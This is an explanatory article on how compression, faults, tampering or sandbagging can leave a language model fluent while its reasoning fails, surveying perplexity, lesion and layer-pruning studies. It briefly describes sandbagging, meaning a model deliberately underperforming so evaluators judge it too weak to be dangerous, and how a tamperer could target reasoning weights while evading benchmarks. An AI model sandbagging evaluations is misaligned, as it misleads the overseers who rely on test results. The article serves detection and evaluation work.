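# Detecting degraded or sabotaged language models that stay fluent but reason poorly

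## What does it mean for fluency and reasoning to come apart?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Fluent writing is an unreliable sign that a model reasons well, though people tend to treat it as one because the best models both write clearly and solve hard problems. Compression, a software fault or deliberate tampering can remove much of a model's ability to reason while leaving its prose as fluent as before. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test can look much the same from outside.

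Suppose a shop sells pencils in boxes of 12, at $3 a box, and a teacher needs 150 pencils. How much will she pay? A model might write:

> To find the total, we first work out how many boxes the teacher needs. Dividing 150 by 12 gives 12.5. Since the shop sells only whole boxes, she should buy 12 boxes. At $3 per box, the total cost is $36.

Twelve boxes hold 144 pencils, so the teacher would be six short. She needs 13 boxes, which cost $39. The response's grammar and tone are faultless, and its division and multiplication are correct. Its only error is rounding down to 12 boxes, which makes the final answer wrong.

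*Fluency* means producing grammatical, coherent, natural-sounding text, whether or not its content is right. *Reasoning* means reaching a correct answer through steps that depend on one another, as in arithmetic, logic, planning or code. Psychologists call it a *dissociation* when one ability fails while another remains.

### How a model produces text

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are learned during training. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them using its own weights. Every layer contains thousands of neurons, units that each combine their inputs into a single number. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has about 32 billion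 weights and 64 layers of 27,648 neurons each, or roughly 1.8 million neurons in all.

The last layer outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In training, the model predicts a hidden token, and the software compares the prediction with the actual token and passes the error back through the layers to adjust the weights. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

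Either "12" or "13" makes a good English sentence after the words "she should buy", but only "13" is arithmetically correct. A model that has become worse at arithmetic can get that one token wrong and still continue in perfect English, because everything after it follows smoothly from "12 boxes".

### Perplexity

Developers often sum up a model's quality by its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly it predicts a given text. Lower is better. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual definition, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

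PP = exp( −(1/t) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₜ) )

Here t is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to a token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the logarithms average −1.04, and the score is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. A perfect predictor would score 1. Loosely, a score of 2.8 means the model was as unsure at each step as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

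Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so it can hide a failure on the one token that matters most. For example, a healthy model that gives each token of a correct 100-token solution a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25. A damaged copy that gives the same 0.8 to 99 of the tokens but only 0.1 to the one that decides the answer has a perplexity of 1.28. Few people would be alarmed by that difference, yet when the damaged copy writes its own solution, it will put a different token at the deciding spot about nine times in ten.

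*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies "compact" decoder-only transformers, a class within the standard design for language models. It proves that if such a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong at very low perplexity. Low perplexity therefore doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, though the proof doesn't establish how often such sequences turn up in ordinary use. The paper also shows that perplexity can favor the less accurate of two models, because a model that gains confidence without a matching gain in accuracy gets a worse perplexity score, even if it makes somewhat fewer mistakes.

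### Two ways to score a test

In a *likelihood-scored test*, the model only ranks fixed answer options by probability and writes no solution. For the pencil problem, the software would attach each of three options ($36, $37.50 and $39) to the question and count the one the model gives the highest probability as its answer. A model guessing at random would be right a third of the time. The options can also be whole passages. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* describes BrainBench, in which the evaluators paired an original research abstract with an altered version and counted the one with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

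In a *generated-answer test*, the model must write out a solution, and a checker grades the final result. Guessing rarely helps, and an early mistake usually makes the rest of the solution wrong.

Three benchmarks come up constantly in this field:

- MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to medicine, and evaluators often score it by likelihood.
- GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems much like the one about pencils, and the model normally writes out its working.
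- AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a checker can mark them automatically.

Likelihood scoring can still expose missing reasoning if the test items are well designed. Han and colleagues used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave credit only when a model gave the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one both times. Random guessing would succeed on a quarter of the pairs. On pairs that tested grammar and other language skills, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 77% and six much larger models averaged 83%. On arithmetic, logic and code, GPT-2 scored 3% and the larger models averaged 85%. GPT-2 scored far below chance because it kept giving the same continuation the higher probability for both problems in a pair.

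### Formal and functional competence

The usual terms for this split come from *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024). *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. It includes agreement, as in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", where the verb has to match "dogs" rather than the closer noun "bedroom". It also includes oddities, such as "a days" being ungrammatical in English while "a beautiful five days in New York" is acceptable. *Functional linguistic competence* is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on logic and mathematics, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and understanding other people.

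Fluency is roughly formal competence plus coherence over longer passages. Reasoning is only one part of functional competence. A model could lose many facts and still reason well about those in its prompt, so a test of factual recall is a poor substitute for a test of reasoning.

Mahowald and colleagues named two fallacies that come from treating language and thought as the same ability. The first is the belief that anything good at language must be good at thought. They attribute it to everyday experience, where long coherent speech nearly always comes from a thinking person, and they note that people credited even Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, with intelligence. The second is the belief that a model that thinks badly must be a bad model of language.

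They judged at the time that models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. The second judgment is now dated, since Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) noted in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that intensive further training had markedly improved reasoning. The distinction between the two kinds of competence still applies, because a model that reasons very well at release has more reasoning ability to lose than GPT-2 had.

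### Brain injuries that split the two

Mahowald and colleagues took the distinction from research on the human brain, where the most direct evidence comes from injuries.

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused in their case by damage to large areas of the brain's left hemisphere. The men heard or read sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and had to pick the matching picture over one with the roles reversed. None of them scored above chance (50 out of 100) on either the spoken or the written version. Yet each got 19 out of 20 on a subtraction test.

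The subtler tests used arithmetic with the same kind of structure as the sentences. Swapping the numbers in "59 − 13" changes the result, just as swapping the man and the lion changes the meaning of the sentence. The three men scored 40, 35 and 37 out of 40 on such subtractions. They could also handle brackets. Working through 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right gives 24 instead of 6, and in 64 problems with brackets of this sort the men made that kind of error four times, once and twice, respectively. All three made other mistakes on the bracket problems, and one of them, a former university professor with advanced mathematical training, got only 11 of 20 ordinary divisions right. But the men couldn't tell who killed whom in a five-word sentence, so they clearly weren't relying on English grammar to do long subtraction.

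*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many more such cases. People with severe aphasia have passed tests of logic, causal reasoning, planning and understanding what others believe. Brain scans of healthy people also suggest that reasoning is separate from language, because the regions that respond to language are largely inactive during mathematics, formal logic and the reading of computer code.

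The opposite pattern, in which fluent speech hides poor reasoning, matters more for judging language models. Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with acquired brain damage who struggle to reason and solve problems but seem to have full command of language. They also cite people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, who can have intellectual disabilities but a near-typical grasp of word meaning and sentence structure.

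In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues quantified the separation between language and reasoning in 80 people with long-standing brain lesions, none with overt aphasia. The language network lies beside the "multiple-demand" system, which is active during many kinds of difficult task, in the frontal and parietal lobes. The researchers mapped both systems using scans of healthy volunteers and calculated how much of each patient's damage fell in each system. They estimated how far each patient's problem solving had dropped by comparing their scores on puzzle tests with the scores predicted from their age and a word-reading test.

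Damage to the multiple-demand system correlated with a larger drop (−0.304), while damage to the language network showed no relation (0.043). When patients had a minute to list as many words as they could beginning with a given letter, language damage predicted worse scores (−0.275) and multiple-demand damage did not. These effects are modest, since a correlation of −0.304 accounts for about 9% of the variation between patients. Listing words that begin with a given letter is also a much narrower skill than writing good prose.

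Researchers dispute parts of this picture. *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*, from Neuroscience News, summarizes a lesion study that tied problem solving mainly to right frontal regions instead of a wider network. Hanna and colleagues mention neuroscientists who think the case for a separate language network relies too heavily on brain imaging, and others who doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated at all. Language and reasoning can also fail together. In *Beyond language*, a study of a dementia that affects language first, patients also did badly on numbers, and worst on calculation. Fedorenko and colleagues expect some cases like this because the two systems are close together in the brain, so one injury can easily damage both. A patient who loses both abilities is therefore weaker evidence against separate systems than a patient who loses only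 one is for them.

### Why one dissociation is weaker evidence than two

If a damaged model writes well but fails at arithmetic, the two tasks may use different machinery, or arithmetic may simply be harder. Davies describes the second explanation in *Double Dissociation*, an analysis of how psychologists argue from brain injuries. He borrows an example from the psychologist Tim Shallice, in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody concludes from this that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

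The rival explanation assumes that a model has a single resource, that damage reduces it, and that performance never improves on any task as the resource shrinks. If good prose needs 30 units out of 100 and arithmetic needs 80, then damage that leaves 50 units produces a fluent model that can't add. Shallice calls this a *resource artefact*. It could explain GPT-2's scores, since the model may just be too small for the harder tasks.

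A *double dissociation* adds the reverse case, in which different damage impairs the prose but not the arithmetic. A single resource cannot explain this case, because any model with enough of it for arithmetic has more than enough for prose. Schmidt and Biafora (2023) prove in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* that, in vision experiments, if one measure rises while another falls, the two cannot both depend on one source in the same direction. Likewise, if writing and arithmetic depended on a single resource, a copy A that writes better than copy B would have more of that resource, and so would calculate at least as well. A pair in which A writes better and B calculates better therefore rules out the single-resource account.

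It has to be the right kind of pair, as these invented scores show.

| Pair | Copy | Writing | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crossover | A | 95 | 70 |
| No crossover | B | 10 | 35 |
| Crossover | A | 95 | 20 |
| Crossover | B | 30 | 85 |

In both pairs, A is better at writing than at arithmetic, and B is better at arithmetic than at writing. In the pair with a crossover, A beats B at writing and B beats A at arithmetic. In the other pair, A beats B at both tasks, so B may just have more of the same damage, provided that as damage increases, writing holds up well at first and then collapses while arithmetic declines steadily. Davies, following Shallice, concludes that it is the comparison between patients that rules out a resource artefact. Researchers who switch off parts of a language model have looked for the same crossover.

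Even a proper crossover does not prove that two tasks depend on separate components. Davies treats that conclusion as an inference to the best explanation, with other explanations still possible. Two components might both serve both tasks, with writing relying more on one and arithmetic more on the other. Or there might be no separate components at all. Two people with blind spots in different places show a perfect double dissociation, but nobody thinks that each patch of the visual field is a separate module.

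Measurement error can also create a false split between fluency and reasoning. A common rule in single-patient studies is to declare a dissociation when someone scores below the normal range on one task and within it on another. In computer simulations, *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* found that this rule often falsely identifies dissociations in healthy people. These errors became rare when the rule also required the gap between the two scores to be unusual in healthy people. An evaluator who sets separate pass marks for fluency and reasoning runs the same risk, since a model can score just above one and just below the other by chance.

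A single dissociation is enough to make a bad model harder to catch. If arithmetic fails before prose does, a check on the prose will come too late, whatever the reason. The double dissociation matters for judging how much damage fluent writing could hide. If fluency and reasoning depend on a single resource, severe enough damage must eventually show in the writing, but if they depend on different parts of the model, reasoning could vanish entirely and the writing might never show it.

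### Three explanations for the same wrong answer

The model that priced the pencils at $36 might simply be weak. If people have good reason to expect better of it, the poor reasoning has three main possible causes.

A *degraded model* has lost ability by accident, through compression, a software fault or a configuration change. Compression might mean *quantization*, which stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits, or *layer pruning*, which removes whole layers. A degraded model misleads people mainly because it usually keeps the original's name, so they go on trusting test scores measured on the original. A fault in the serving software can be even harder to catch because it may affect only some requests, and an evaluator who tests an unaffected server will miss it.

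A *tampered model* is one whose weights or computation someone has altered on purpose, without authorization. Tampering is a worse problem for the evaluator than accidental damage, because the person responsible can run the public benchmarks too. They can keep adjusting the model until it passes every check they expect, and confine the damage to subjects that nobody is likely to test. A broad set of questions has a fair chance of revealing accidental damage, but an evaluator looking for tampering also has to try to pick questions that the tamperer did not anticipate.

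*Sandbagging* means that a model scores below its ability on an evaluation, either on purpose or because it was trained to. The evaluator then wrongly concludes that the model lacks an ability and may approve it as too weak to be dangerous, although the model can show that ability again after the test.

These causes can overlap, since an intruder might tamper with a model to make it sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The natural check for degradation and tampering is to compare the model with a *reference model*, meaning a trusted copy or trusted past scores of the same model. That comparison may be useless against sandbagging, because the trusted copy might hold back in the same way. The usual remedy for sandbagging is *elicitation*, which means prompting or training a model to perform as well as it can. Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with patients who feign impairment,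 and they have designed tests to detect it.

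## Can part of a model be switched off so that it writes well but reasons badly?

Anyone with a copy of a language model's weights can switch off or replace chosen parts of the model, test which abilities fail, then undo the damage and try again. Researchers call this kind of damage a *lesion* or *ablation*. They have used it to cut large models' reasoning scores sharply while barely changing their grammar scores. It is less clear that a model damaged this way would still write whole pages of good prose, or that untargeted damage would have the same effect.

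### Finding the neurons behind a task

The most direct evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who gave six models of 24 to 123 billion weights a battery of 46 tasks. Eight tasks covered language, 20 covered formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine covered physical reasoning and nine covered social reasoning. Each task consisted of near-identical pairs like 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, which are called *minimal pairs*:

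- **Language:** "The actress" calls for "stands", and "The actresses" calls for "stand".
- **Formal reasoning:** 132 − 129 is 3, and 130 − 129 is 1.
- **Physical reasoning:** Rough charcoal absorbs a flashlight's beam, and a shiny knife blade reflects it.
- **Social reasoning:** Ali feels joyful after winning a competition and sad after losing it.

The researchers kept only the pairs that a model got right both times, because a model that can't do a task may have no mechanism for doing it.

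To learn whether a neuron matters for addition, they could have run the problem 86 + 15 while giving that one neuron the value it takes on 86 + 16, then checked how far the model's answer moved from 101 toward 102. But in Qwen2.5-32B this would take about 1.8 million runs for every problem, one per neuron. *Attribution patching* estimates all of those effects at once:

attribution of neuron i = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

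Here zᵢ is the neuron's output on the original problem and zᵢ′ is its output on the alternative. L measures how strongly the model prefers the original's answer to the alternative's. The last term, the gradient, is how much L changes when the neuron's output changes slightly. Running the model once on each version of the problem gives the outputs, and a single backward pass through the layers gives all the gradients.

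Suppose a neuron outputs 2.0 for 86 + 15 and 0.5 for 86 + 16, and its gradient is 0.4. Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. If another neuron's output differs by 3.0 between the two problems but its gradient is only 0.01, its attribution is 0.03. That second neuron responds to the difference between the problems but has little effect on the answer.

The formula assumes each neuron's effect is linear, which is only roughly true. Hanna and colleagues, who use a refined version of the method, note that it ranks parts of a model better than it measures their effects. Han and colleagues mainly needed the ranking. They added up each neuron's scores over all the problems in a task and took the top 0.1%, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

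The researchers then compared the lists. On average, 12.9% of the neurons on either list appeared on both when the two tasks were in the same domain, and 3.0% did when the tasks were in different domains. Shared vocabulary could explain this, because physics questions mention objects and social questions mention feelings, so the researchers also grouped the tasks by how similar their wording was. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, the best grouping by wording scored 0.39 and the grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78.

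### Switching them off

Overlapping lists don't prove that the neurons affect the model's answers, so Han and colleagues tested this by changing the neurons' values. They took the top neurons for one task, such as addition, and ran the model on a different task, such as a syllogism. They replaced the values of only those neurons with the values from the other version of the syllogism, then measured how far accuracy fell. Pairing each of the 46 tasks with the 45 others gave 2,070 combinations.

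| Neurons replaced | Drop on other tasks in the same domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning could be due to chance (p = 0.074). The other differences are statistically significant, and the overall pattern held in all six models.

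The most worrying result for anyone who treats fluent text as a sign of a healthy model is that language accuracy fell by an average of only 0.4 points when the researchers replaced neurons from the three reasoning domains. Intact models averaged 83% on language and 85% on formal reasoning. Replacing formal-reasoning neurons would leave a typical model at about 83% on language and 53% on formal reasoning, while replacing language neurons would leave it at about 63% and 85%. A single resource shared by both abilities cannot produce this crossover.

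However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Swapping in values from the other version of a problem not only silences a neuron but also pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with gentler methods. Swapping in misleading values lowered formal reasoning scores by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to their average values lowered them by 8.0 and setting them to zero by 6.2. Zeroing the reasoning neurons lowered language scores by only about 0.3 points, so the damage was still selective. But reasoning fell only from 85% to 79%, so the model could still reason.

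Larger lesions do more harm and are less selective. In the same model, replacing the top 0.05% of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and about 1.2 points outside it. Replacing the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points outside it. It may therefore be hard to destroy one kind of reasoning this way without visible harm elsewhere.

These experiments scored one short answer at a time, by likelihood. To see how a lesion affects ordinary writing, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how two identical rubber bands would differ when stretched and released if one had been left in a hot car for several days and the other kept at room temperature. The heat-aged band should pull back more weakly and return less fully to its original length, and the intact model answered correctly in good English. With the top 5% of language neurons set to zero, the model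 still got the physics right but made errors of grammar and word form. With the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, its grammar was fine, but it wrote that the heat-aged band would return more closely to its original length.

A reader would struggle to catch the failure in that last answer. But it is one answer to one question, and the researchers inspected it without scoring it.

### Deleting a model's mathematics

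In *Math Neurosurgery* (2024), Christ, Gottesman and colleagues tested written solutions more systematically, using five models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They looked for individual weights instead of whole neurons. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal reaching it, once while the model read math problems and once while it read reading-comprehension passages or general-knowledge questions. Then they set to zero the weights that ranked near the top for math but not for the other material.

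In a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights, fewer than 2% of the weights ranked high for math but not for other material, and zeroing them removed nearly all of the model's ability on GSM8K. The researchers compared this with a *matched random control*, in which they removed the same number of weights chosen at random. Removing the math weights lowered scores on reading comprehension and MMLU by about as much as random removal did. When the researchers instead removed all the top math weights, including those that also ranked high for other material, the model lost its other abilities too. Models evidently use most of their math weights for other tasks as well.

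These results avoid two weaknesses of the larger study, because the researchers zeroed the weights instead of feeding in misleading values and had the models write out their solutions. But Christ and colleagues tried eight cutoffs for what counted as a top weight and reported whichever worked best, so their figures show the effect of a well-tuned lesion.

In samples of the damaged model's writing, its answers to reading and general-knowledge questions were still coherent, but its answer to a math problem was not. None of these answers was both well written and badly reasoned. Someone who only chatted with the model about subjects other than math might have missed the damage, which a word problem would have revealed at once.

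### Evidence for a weaker separation

Other researchers have found the boundary between language and reasoning harder to locate. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a technique from brain scanning. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then picked the 1% of units that responded most selectively to the sentences. Zeroing those units severely impaired the language of all ten models. Given the opening "The quick brown fox", one model continued "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the researchers zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units instead, it finished the sentence normally.

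Researchers looked for units involved in reasoning by comparing each model's activity on hard and easy arithmetic. They expected that zeroing the most selective 1% of units would reduce performance more on difficult math problems than on easy ones. Only three of the ten models clearly showed this pattern.

That result is weaker evidence against separation than it looks. None of the models had more than 13 billion weights, while the smallest in Han and colleagues' main analysis had 24 billion. A unit can also be more active during hard problems without contributing to the answer, whereas attribution patching estimates effects on the answer.

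AlKhamissi and colleagues also point out that a model without its language units can't do any task posed in words, because it can't understand the question. Yet when Han and colleagues zeroed the top 0.1% of language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy in the other domains fell by only 0.7 points. Hanna and colleagues think the choice of units could explain the collapse. A few units in every model have outputs up to 20 times larger than their neighbors', so a search for large differences in activity tends to find them. Setting them to zero puts the model in a state that didn't occur in training, which could wreck its output even if the units had no special role in language. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a random sample would contain few of these units.

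Hanna and colleagues looked for *circuits*, small sets of connections that can do a task almost alone. A circuit had to keep at least 85% of the model's performance when everything else received values from an altered version of the problem. In five models of 2 to 8 billion weights, they compared five tasks of linguistic form, such as subject-verb agreement, with five that draw on facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation.

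If models had a distinct language system, the circuits for the form tasks should share many connections. They shared a median of 15%, compared with 11% between a form task and one of the other five tasks. The separation was clearer when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task. Form circuits recovered a median of 11% of the performance on other form tasks, and circuits for the other five tasks recovered a median of 14% on one another's tasks. When circuits were run on tasks from the other group, the medians were only 1% and 5%.

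Han and colleagues may have found higher overlap within domains partly because several of their arithmetic tasks pose the same kind of sum in digits and in words. Only one of the five non-form tasks in the circuit study tested formal reasoning, and it only required picking a later year. When Hanna and colleagues added a simple arithmetic task for one model, the arithmetic circuit didn't closely resemble any other, including the one for picking a later year.

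All the circuits ran through the same feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that contain the neurons, from the bottom of the model to the top. Damage to these shared blocks would probably harm both writing and reasoning.

### Damage that nobody aimed at reasoning

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights at random, which is closer to accidental damage than selecting neurons by their attribution scores. They used five models of about a billion weights, and for each lesion they set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of one block of weights in one layer to zero. They made 2,528 such lesions and collected 112,426 outputs. Another language model checked each output for symptoms that clinicians look for in people with aphasia.

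Between 57% and 59% of the outputs had at least one symptom, depending on which part of the layer the lesion hit. But the symptoms mostly differed from those in people. The damaged models got stuck in repetition in 43% of outputs, compared with 11% of the speech samples from people with and without aphasia. Empty speech, which flows but conveys little, appeared in 14% of the human samples and 0.2% of the models' outputs. The repetition is partly due to the test, because the researchers had the models always choose the most likely next token, which encourages loops.

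An earlier paper, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), reported a close match between lesioned models and types of human aphasia. Roll and colleagues also found some resemblance, but much larger differences. So the human evidence that language and reasoning can separate is a poor guide to how a broken model will sound.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution, which is that removing part of a model can seem to cause a specific impairment merely because researchers kept searching until one answer came out right. The researchers searched 11 models for sets of attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens, whose removal made a model talk like a patient with a particular type of aphasia. The search succeeded in 17 of 22 attempts for Wernicke's aphasia,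 in which speech is fluent but makes little sense, and in 15 of 22 for Broca's aphasia, which breaks up a person's grammar. On new prompts, however, the lesioned models showed the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. Otherwise their language was just generally worse.

In their main experiment, Han and colleagues guarded against this by always testing a lesion on a different task from the one they used to find it. The rubber-band answer is more vulnerable to this problem because it comes from a single prompt.

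Damage may be harder to detect in large models than in small ones. In a model of 7 billion weights, Roll and colleagues could zero an entire block of weights in a single layer without causing any detectable symptom. The repetition returned only when they damaged several layers at once. They didn't test whether the single-layer damage had harmed the model's reasoning, and their checklist would not have revealed such harm, because it covers symptoms of aphasia, which don't include errors like a wrong sum in a well-written sentence.

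### When reasoning fails and perplexity rises

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured both reasoning and perplexity in the same damaged models. They used two small "hybrid" models, which combine ordinary attention with a second mechanism that needs less computation to carry information through a text. Qwen3.5-0.8B uses linear attention, which has its own layers, and Falcon-H1-0.5B uses a state-space pathway, which runs beside attention in every layer. They switched off one mechanism at a time throughout each model.

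| Model | Switched off | GSM8K score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 35% | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Linear attention | 0% | 268,337 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Ordinary attention | 0% | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 40% | 5.6 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | State-space pathway | 3% | 295 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Ordinary attention | 0% | 17.7 |

GSM8K scores fell to zero or nearly zero every time, while perplexity rose by a factor of about 3 to 35,200. A model with a perplexity of 268,337 can hardly be writing sentences. The Falcon model without attention came closest to staying fluent while losing its reasoning, since it solved none of 100 problems but still predicted text moderately well. The damage would still have been detectable from its perplexity, because a threefold rise is far more than anyone would expect from a healthy copy of the same model.

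Borobia and colleagues also ran matched random controls. Removing random parts lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks to between 19.9% and 20.6%, and removing the chosen parts lowered it to between 19.8% and 21.0%. Four of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a model that got about a quarter of those questions right by guessing and solved nothing on GSM8K would average about 20%. The similar scores therefore don't show that only the amount of damage matters, because both kinds of removal left accuracy too low for any difference between them to show.

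Perplexity has no such floor, and it did depend on which parts were removed. Removing Qwen's six ordinary attention layers raised its perplexity to 625. Removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154 over five attempts, but nearly all of that came from one attempt that removed the model's first layer. The other four averaged about 350. The effect of accidental damage on a model's text can therefore depend on whether one critical part is damaged.

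Smaller lesions produced a clearer difference between the benchmarks. When the researchers switched off Falcon's state-space pathway in only the last third of its layers, its MMLU score fell from 56.8% to 53.8%, but its GSM8K score fell from 40% to 16%. When they switched off attention in the middle third, MMLU fell to 44.1% and GSM8K to zero. They used only 50 GSM8K problems for these tests, so the scores are rough, but drops of 24 and 40 points are too large to be due to chance. They reported no perplexity for these partial lesions, so it is unclear whether the text would have shown the damage.

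### Could such damage go unnoticed?

The grammar scores in Han and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether a model can write well while reasoning badly, because correct grammar is only part of fluency. Their eight language tasks required answers such as the right verb form, the plural of an invented word or the category that sapphires belong to. One of the lesioned models in Roll and colleagues' study described a picture by writing "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. That sentence is grammatical, so a model in that state might do well on most of the eight tasks, even though any reader would know it was broken.

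A better experiment would test both writing and reasoning in the same lesioned model. The model would write long answers on many subjects, for graders who don't know which copy is damaged, and work through problems whose final answers a checker can mark. None of the studies described here did both on a large scale. Han and colleagues had the cleanest lesions but examined very little free writing. Roll and colleagues graded a great deal of writing but didn't test reasoning. Borobia and colleagues tested written solutions but used perplexity to measure the text.

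Which neurons are disabled also makes a large difference. In Qwen2.5-32B, the top 0.1% of neurons for one task is about 1,770 neurons. A fault that disabled 1,770 neurons at random would hit fewer than two of those top neurons on average, so a random accident is very unlikely to reproduce the lesions that Han and colleagues made.

Someone tampering with a model could deliberately target its reasoning, and might need only a few examples to do it. Christ and colleagues found that their method worked nearly as well when they identified the relevant weights using only one math problem and one non-math question, though it then did more harm to other abilities. The person would need access to the weights. To hide the damage, they would also have to keep the model from giving the incoherent math answers that revealed it in that study.

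Accidental damage has to produce good writing with bad reasoning in another way, by weakening the whole model until its most fragile abilities fail. The partial lesions in Falcon fit this account, since arithmetic suffered most even though nobody chose those parts for their role in it. GSM8K may simply be the hardest of the tests. An evaluator needs to know how much reasoning a particular kind of damage destroys before the text starts to look wrong. Lesion experiments can't measure this for compression or a serving fault, which spread damage through a model in different ways.

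## What is lost when whole layers are removed?

A model can still run after layer pruning because each layer only revises the numbers that pass through it, so the layers after a gap still receive usable input. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The pruned model generated text 1.3 times as fast and used 22% less memory. After retraining, it kept about 90% of its score on likelihood-scored tests, but only 63.4% on tests that required it to write out its answers.

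### Choosing the layers

The usual method removes the layers that change their input least. It scores each layer by its *Block Influence*:

BI = 1 − average of cos(h_in, h_out)

Here h_in is the list of numbers that enters the layer for one token, and h_out is the list that leaves it. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Researchers average it over a sample of text, often ordinary web pages. A layer with an average cosine of 0.97 scores 0.03, so researchers would remove it before a layer with an average of 0.80, which scores 0.20.

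Block Influence measures how much a layer changes its input, regardless of what the change does. A layer that makes "13" more probable than "12" in a few sums and does little else will have a low score.

A simpler rule, called reverse order, removes layers from the end of the model. A slower one tries removing each layer in turn, deletes the one whose removal lowers a benchmark score least, and repeats the search on the remaining layers.

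### Retraining after pruning

Shrestha and colleagues pruned 25% of the layers from four models with 2 to 8 billion weights each. They had the intact version of each model answer tens of thousands of general prompts, then trained the pruned version on those answers. This usually worked better than training on the answers supplied with the prompts. They adjusted only a small set of added weights so that the work would fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor.

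The table shows how much of their original scores the models kept after the researchers removed layers chosen by Block Influence. The likelihood column averages seven multiple-choice tests. The generated-answer column averages GSM8K, two programming tests and XSUM, a test of summarizing news articles.

| Model | Likelihood-scored | Generated-answer | GSM8K alone | XSUM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
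| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 63.4% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9% | 45.5% | 25.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 46.8% | 32.9% | 86.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 42.1% | 39.5% | 6.6% |

Guessing accounts for some of the gap, because a model that guessed at random would keep about half of Llama's average on the seven multiple-choice tests and almost nothing on GSM8K. But Llama kept about 83% of its above-chance score, which is still well above 63.4%.

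Gemma and Qwen could still summarize an article but failed most of the word problems they used to solve, so they fit the pattern of fluent text with poor reasoning. Mistral doesn't fit it, because anyone who asked it for a summary would probably have noticed the damage.

A pruned copy of Llama missing only its last two layers kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its summarization score. Another copy, with eight layers removed by Block Influence, kept about 75% of each. The first copy was better at mathematics and the second at summaries, which doesn't fit the idea that removing more layers simply reduces one general ability. The first copy's summaries may have scored badly for a reason other than poor prose, such as running on too long.

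Shrestha and colleagues then tried to repair GSM8K performance. They had the intact models generate eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem and trained the pruned models on about 54,000 of these, this time adjusting every weight. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, against 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, against 89.4%, although the researchers had used GSM8K training problems to choose which of its layers to remove. Mistral reached only 11.3%, against 46.1%.

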